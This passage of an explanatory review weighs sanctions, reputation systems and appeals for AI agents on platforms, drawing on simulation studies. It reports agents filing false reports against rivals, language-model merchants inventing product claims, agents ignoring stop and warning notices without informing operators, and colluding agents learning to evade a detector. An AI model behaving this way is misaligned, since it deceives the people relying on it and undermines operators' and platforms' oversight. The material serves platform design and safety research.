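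The true labels also came from a language model, GPT-5 mini, and can be wrong. Ye and Steinhardt compared them with the labels of the stronger model that reviewed the records. Among the agents that GPT-5 mini had labelled compliant, the stronger model found violations by 13% of social media agents, 28% of chatbots and 37% of fishing agents. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative. The same errors could make false positives look more common than they were, because some of the removals they counted as wrongful may have been correct.

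The timing of a removal could distort the labels too. GPT-5 mini labelled an agent a violator if it broke a rule in any round, and an agent removed in round two has far fewer chances to do so than one that stays for all 15. Mechanisms that remove agents quickly may therefore appear to punish more innocent agents than they do. GPT-5 mini could also read the agents' private reasoning, while the checker saw only their actions, so the checker could miss a violation that was evident only in the reasoning.

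Real agents would be harder to classify than those in the simulations, which were either good or bad from the start. An ordinary operator's agent might report honestly most of the time but exaggerate when a close rival is involved. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could treat reports against direct competitors with more suspicion. It could also require each agent to review another chosen at random, which would make it harder to single out a rival. Removal was the only sanction they tested, so the results don't show how much damage a milder one would have prevented.

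### Reputations that agents can abandon

A reporter with a reputation of 0.29 would do better to return under a new name and start again at 0.67. The simulations did not allow this, but it would be easy on a platform with cheap accounts. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies a related problem in markets that entrust more business to agents with better reputations. Those agents can gain more by cheating once, so reputation alone may not be enough to deter them, and financial penalties can help.

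A platform could apply this to reporting by requiring a small deposit with each report and keeping it if the report is rejected. Suppose removing a rival is worth $100 and the checker wrongly confirms 2% of false reports. By the condition above, a deposit of $2.05 is enough to make lying unprofitable. An honest reporter whose report has a 5% chance of being rejected would lose about 10 cents per report on average, far less than it risks under Backfire. The platform would still have to pay honest agents at least enough to cover that loss to make reporting worthwhile.

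Fake accounts can also corrupt agents' reputations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback on agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating AI agents on a blockchain. The main effect of removing feedback that appeared to come from fake identities was to leave many agents with no feedback. Filtering out suspicious reporters may therefore leave a platform with too little information to judge its agents.

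### Do the remaining agents behave better?

Ye and Steinhardt measured whether the mechanisms removed the right agents, but not whether the remaining agents broke fewer rules as a result. Those agents had little information to respond to. They knew that violations and reports could lead to removal, and they received a list of removed agents each round, but they did not learn who had reported whom or which reports the checker had examined. A false reporter would have had no direct way to find out that its reputation was falling.

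Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested deterrence in a simulated marketplace where language-model merchants write product listings. The platform cannot check whether a product is really waterproof, so it relies on customers' complaints, which include mistakes by satisfied buyers. It lowers a merchant's reputation by:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

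Here D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform forgives, r is the merchant's current reputation and c sets the overall strength. The λ term makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, because buyers are less likely to notice when a trusted merchant lies.

Forgiving a normal level of complaints protected honest merchants. About 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the platform forgave a complaint rate of up to about 7.5%. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, 89% when the platform forgave nothing, and 96% under a standard reputation formula from the same family as RepVote's.

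The penalty alone reduced merchants' sales but barely changed how often they invented product features. Their behaviour changed when software also added a note after each fall in reputation, which asked the merchant to consider what might have caused it but did not mention honesty. When the merchants kept this note in memory, the share of their added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general reminder to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. Lost sales can therefore deter these agents, but the agents may need help to connect the loss with what they did.

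Yang and colleagues also tested merchants that tried to lie as much as they could without being penalized, but not rivals that file false complaints. An honest merchant with 1,000 buyers would receive about 50 mistaken complaints and face no penalty until the total passed 75. A competitor with 26 fake customers could get that merchant penalized.

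## Which kinds of sanction do the least harm when they are wrong?

Short restrictions that end by themselves usually do the least harm for the protection they give. If a platform wrongly slows an agent down for an hour, the operator loses at most an hour's work, whereas an operator whose agent is wrongly removed for good may lose its whole business there. A mistaken warning does even less harm, but warnings stop almost nothing. A platform choosing between sanctions therefore has to consider what a compliant agent would lose, how much of that an appeal could restore, and how much harm the sanction would prevent even if nobody changed their behaviour in response. The last point matters most for agents that keep no memory of earlier sanctions.

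### Six sanctions compared

| Sanction | Loss to a compliant agent | What an appeal can restore | Harm prevented if nobody is deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Very little | Everything | Almost none |
| Rate limit | Some work, mostly through delay | Speed, but not work that came too late | Most high-volume harm, but few single acts |
| Temporary freeze | All work during the freeze | Access, but not missed work | Nearly all, until the freeze ends |
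| Forfeited deposit | The money | Everything, if the platform still holds it | None, unless the operator can't afford another |
| Reputation loss | Customers, for as long as the score stays low | The score, but perhaps not the customers | Some, if customers stay away |
| Permanent removal | All future work on the platform | Access, if the platform kept the account and data | Nearly all, until the operator returns under a new name |

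Warnings sent to an agent may never reach its operator. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had a server send notices to five language-model agents as they logged in. In 100 trials with a warning, no agent told its operator about it. Notices asking agents to limit their pace had no measurable effect. In a related test, software that ended the session when a stop notice appeared worked in all 120 trials, while agents left to stop by themselves did so in 23%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may respond to notices more reliably. Even so, a platform should send warnings directly to the operator and enforce rate limits itself.

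Rate limits work best when violators need more speed than compliant agents do. Suppose 32% of flagged agents are violators, as in the first example, and each does $30 of harm an hour, while each compliant agent does $10 of useful work. Freezing 100 flagged agents prevents $960 of harm and $680 of useful work an hour. A rate limit that stops 90% of the violators' activity but only 20% of the compliant agents' work prevents $864 of harm and $136 of useful work. A rate limit would be useless against an agent that can empty a customer's account with one transfer.

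A freeze can also do damage by interrupting a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so Munirathinam's proposed standard lets a halted agent complete the minimum needed to reach a safe state. Reversing what the agent has already done is harder. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds only two technical artifacts that clearly describe recovery or rollback, and notes that restoring a file does not recall a notification already sent.

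Permanent removal stops the most harm from an individual agent, but other agents may adapt. In a simulation in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), 10 malicious agents worked among 100 benign ones, and the survivors learned from the behaviour of those the platform had banned. Over five rounds, the share of malicious agents that the detector recognised fell from about 90% to 75%. The platform banned no benign agents, but with only 100 of them, a true error rate of up to about 3% could produce that result.

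The harm from a wrongful removal also depends on what other platforms do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a scheme in which agents that serve a sanctioned agent risk sanctions themselves. This would make removal much harder to escape, but one platform's mistake could then shut a compliant agent out of every market. Temporary exclusion, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists among the possible sanctions, limits the harm from a mistake even if the operator never appeals.

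### What the SWARM simulations measured

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) compares several sanctions in a simulator called SWARM. Agents in the simulator propose interactions to one another, and a formula uses signals such as task progress and rejected work to estimate the probability that each interaction is beneficial. "Toxicity" is the average probability that an accepted interaction is harmful. Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with different agents and rules, each with five random seeds.

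The headline result, that strict rules reduced welfare by 40% (from 181.38 to 108.50) while toxicity stayed at 0.300, doesn't isolate the effect of the rules on welfare, because the two scenarios also differ in other ways. The baseline has five agents and the strict scenario has seven, with three honest agents in each. The seven include an adversarial agent that tries to do harm. Good interactions are also worth more in the strict scenario, and bad ones cause larger losses.

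Better evidence comes from tests that start with the strict scenario and change one rule at a time:

| Rule | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on interactions | None | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| | 10% (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
| Freeze when an agent's toxicity exceeds | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| | 0.35 (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
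| | 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| Share of interactions audited | None | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 25% (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Reputation kept from one round to the next | 100% | 0.292 | 117.7 |
| | 90% | 0.299 | 109.5 |
| | 70% | 0.303 | 108.2 |

Only freezes reduced toxicity at any setting. Compared with the loosest limit, a limit of 0.35 cut toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. A limit of 0.20 cut welfare by 74% without reducing toxicity, probably because of false positives. The average score of an honest agent, reported elsewhere in the paper, implies a toxicity of about 0.26, so a limit of 0.20 would freeze ordinary honest agents, while 0.35 would spare most of them.

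Taxes and reputation decay fall on every agent, whether or not it did anything wrong, so it's unsurprising that neither improved safety. Some of the measured welfare loss may come from how welfare is calculated. It appears to be the sum of the agents' payoffs, which leaves out whatever the tax revenue could pay for. The payoffs also include points for reputation, so reputation decay directly lowers measured welfare.

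The same problem affects the most dramatic result. Welfare was +262 when none of the expected harm from agents' interactions was deducted from their payoffs, and −67 when all of it was. Agents behaved exactly the same at every setting, so toxicity stayed at 0.315 and welfare fell in a straight line, by about 33 points for each extra tenth of the harm deducted. The payoff formulas make a separate deduction for each of the two parties to an interaction. If the test used the same rate for both, deducting the full harm from each counted it twice. Deducting half from each would count it once, and welfare at that setting was +97. On this reading, the activity had a net benefit, and the negative figure comes from double counting.

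These agents follow scripts and mostly can't change their behaviour to avoid a charge, so the simulations exclude deterrence almost entirely. Any fine looks like a pure cost if those paying it can't change what they do in response. In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt let the standard for accepting interactions adapt. With agents paying the full charge, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137% compared with a fixed standard.

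Toxicity is also a poor measure of containment, because it is an average over accepted interactions. A freeze that halves the number of interactions could halve the total harm and leave toxicity unchanged. Toxicity can also fail to show when safeguards block too much. In a scenario with four honest and four adversarial agents, toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline, but total welfare reached only 110 because the safeguards had stopped all activity by the later rounds.

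### Waiting for more than one flag

A platform can start with a mild sanction and save severe ones for agents it flags repeatedly. *Deliberative Curation* proposes warnings, then rate limits, then suspended privileges and finally a ban. Violations count for more if they involve coordination or abuse of the system, and an agent moves to the next sanction only if it commits enough violations within a set period.

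As with a second judge, repeated flags help most if the detector's mistakes are independent. Suppose the detector flags 5% of compliant actions (f) and 90% of violations (t), and a platform removes an agent only after three inspected actions in a row are flagged. If the mistakes are independent, the platform removes 0.05³ = 0.0125% of compliant agents and 0.9³ = 73% of agents that broke the rule all three times. But if the mistakes are fully correlated, whatever causes the first wrongful flag also causes the next two, and the platform still removes 5% of compliant agents.

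Even a slight correlation between wrongful flags can greatly increase wrongful removals. If 0.5% of compliant agents have some permanent feature that always triggers the detector, such as an unusual tool, and the remaining wrongful flags are random, the platform removes about 0.51% of compliant agents, 40 times the figure for independent errors. Before removing an agent, the platform should therefore check a different kind of evidence, such as the operator's own records, instead of running the same detector again.

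To see how the ladder affects incentives, suppose the first flag leads to a rate limit costing the operator $1, the second to a freeze costing $10, and the third to removal costing $1,000. The table gives expected losses over three inspected actions.

| Agent | Detector's errors | Removal at the first flag | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies each time | Independent | $143 | $0.34 |
| Breaks the rule each time | Independent | $999 | $740 |
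| Complies each time | Fully correlated | $50 | $51 |
| Breaks the rule each time | Fully correlated | $900 | $910 |

If errors are independent, the ladder removes nearly all of a compliant operator's losses and still exposes persistent violators to a large loss. But it hardly deters a single violation. Breaking the rule once in the three actions adds only about $3.70 to the expected loss, compared with $767 if the first flag means removal. A platform therefore needs to skip the lower steps for acts that do serious harm the first time.

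Flags also have to expire. With f = 5%, a compliant agent that takes 100 inspected actions has an 88% chance of collecting at least three flags. If each flag expires after ten actions, the chance of at least three in any given stretch of ten is about 1.2%. However, an agent that breaks the rule once every ten actions will then usually stay on the lowest step.

### Faulty agents and forgetful ones

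*Deliberative Curation* treats a malfunctioning agent differently from a dishonest one. If an agent's errors look random, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, the system quarantines it. The agent's votes count for less and its work goes into a low-priority queue, but it doesn't move up the ladder of sanctions. The operator can also start the quarantine by reporting a fault. If nobody repairs the agent in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

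Whether an agent's errors look random is an imperfect guide to its intent. A bug can make an agent repeat the same harmful mistake every time, which would look deliberate, while a dishonest agent could add random errors to get the milder treatment. Quarantine is still a sensible response to both kinds of agent, as long as it limits the damage while the operator investigates.

For an agent that keeps no memory between sessions, the protocol relies on containment. The system enforces the rate limit or suspension whether or not the agent knows about it. Agents and operators can look up their current status, and at the higher steps the system also notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

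Nobody has shown that this ladder works. *Deliberative Curation* tested the wider protocol with 100 simulated agents and reports that no agent triggered even the first sanction in 30 runs of each scenario. It also reports that 3.3% to 6.8% of honest and faulty agents received a sanction at the second level or above. These two results contradict each other, and the percentages were identical when the ladder was switched off, so they are not evidence about the ladder's false positives.

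In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a ladder of sanctions in a market where 18 language-model agents bartered goods and could cheat by taking goods without delivering their own. An agent first received a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension, and moved back down the ladder after two clean rounds. Some triggers, such as completing fewer than two trades in five rounds, could easily catch honest agents.

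Honest agents earned an average of 318 points both with the ladder and without any formal rules in the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat. In the last 50 rounds, when 16 of the 34 agents were programmed to cheat, honest agents averaged 319 points with the ladder and 283 without formal rules. This is what one would hope for from a ladder with mild first steps, but each figure comes from a single run.

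A neutral mediator did better than any punishment. If both traders chose to use it, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Honest agents earned 1,556 points over the run, compared with 1,288 under the ladder and 1,209 without formal rules. A platform that can make a violation impossible in this way doesn't risk punishing anyone for it by mistake.

### How an appeal should work

An appeal is useful because the sanctioned party often has evidence that the platform's logs lack, such as a customer's approval. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that letting disappointed parties start appeals uses this knowledge at low cost, since the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases.

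The operator should normally file the appeal, since the agent may not remember the action or be able to act while frozen. Software can collect the records. In *Deliberative Curation*, only agents with a high reputation can dispute a decision about content. If the same rule applied to sanctions, an agent that wrongly lost its reputation couldn't challenge the loss. The operator also needs prompt notice of the sanction, the rule applied and the action that triggered it. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, people without notice and an identifier for the action can't find the process for contesting it.

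A fresh reviewer should hear the case, as *Deliberative Curation* requires in disputes, though one built on a similar model may repeat the error.

The appeal has to be fast because an agent can lose a lot of work in a day. Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value agreements, but note that this process works only at human speed. A platform could have software check the operator's evidence within minutes and a person examine the difficult cases within hours. If nobody confirms a freeze by a fixed deadline, it should end automatically, so that the platform's backlog doesn't harm the operator.

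Whether a sanction should continue during an appeal depends on whether keeping it or lifting it would be likely to do more harm. With 32% precision, continuing a freeze is worthwhile if a violator would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm per hour as a compliant agent would lose by being frozen. Below that ratio, a rate limit may be a reasonable compromise. The platform should postpone anything it can't reverse, such as deleting data or paying out a forfeited deposit, until the appeal is over. *Deliberative Curation* takes a similar approach to urgent reports of illegal or dangerous content. Its system hides the content first and reviews it fully afterwards.

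### Charging for appeals

If appeals are free, software can file one against every sanction. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) gives the condition under which a fee leaves only the valid ones:

expected gain if the sanction was wrongful > cost of appealing + fee > expected gain if it was correct

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful sanctions and 25% of correct ones, and that preparing an appeal costs $1. If a successful appeal recovers the whole loss, these fees would deter violators without deterring operators who were wrongly sanctioned:

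| Loss from the sanction | Fee the platform keeps | Fee it refunds if the appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Below $0.80 | Below $8 |
| $20 | $4 to $17 | $5.33 to $170 |
| $1,000 | $249 to $899 | $332 to $8,990 |

A flat appeal fee of $10 works for the $20 sanction, but it deters valid appeals against the $2 sanction and fails to deter violators who have lost $1,000 from appealing. A refundable fee equal to half the loss works in all three cases. It would still be a problem for an operator that is short of money or doubts the platform will recognise its mistake.

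Britain's employment tribunal fees show how badly a poorly designed fee can work. In 2013 the government began charging individual workers £390 or £1,200 to bring a claim, partly to deter weak ones. Claims fell by about two-thirds. In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court found that low-value claims had fallen more than others and struck down the fees. The court reasoned that a fee can make it irrational to pursue a modest claim unless the claimant is virtually certain to win and recover the fee. The quality of claims did not clearly improve either. According to Sarah Bowen's review of the judgment, the government conceded it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases remained.

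Ng and Shen tested a complaint system with similar incentives. A victim of cheating paid 1 point to complain, received 3 if the complaint succeeded, and paid another 2 if it failed. Complaining was worthwhile only for an agent more than 60% sure of winning, and agents rarely complained. Honest agents earned only 852 points in total. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the penalty. But before any programmed cheats arrived, earnings were already a third below those in the market without formal rules, so something else may also have gone wrong in that run.

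Even a well-chosen fee can stop deterring violators from appealing if reviewers rely on it to screen them out. Once most appeals come from innocent operators, a reviewer could learn that nearly every appeal deserves to succeed and stop examining the evidence. Violators would then start appealing too. Shavell assumes that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. A platform would have to impose the same restriction on an automated reviewer, particularly one trained on past appeals.

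### Paying for mistakes

A platform could compensate operators for missed work by paying them a fixed amount for each hour of wrongful suspension, which would be easier to calculate than their actual losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes something similar for users harmed by agents, with insurance based on promises that the agent's provider registers in advance.

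Fines on violators may not cover compensation for wrongly sanctioned operators. In the first example, the detector correctly flagged 9,500 violations and wrongly flagged 19,800 compliant actions. If each violator paid $20 and each wrongly sanctioned operator received $20, the fines would cover less than half of the compensation. The platform would have to pay the rest, which would give it a reason to improve the detector.

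Appeals can improve initial decisions even without compensation. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that judges make better decisions when they expect a higher court to correct bad ones. A detector does not respond to the prospect of reversal, so the benefit depends on whether the people who maintain it are held accountable for reversals and use them to correct it.
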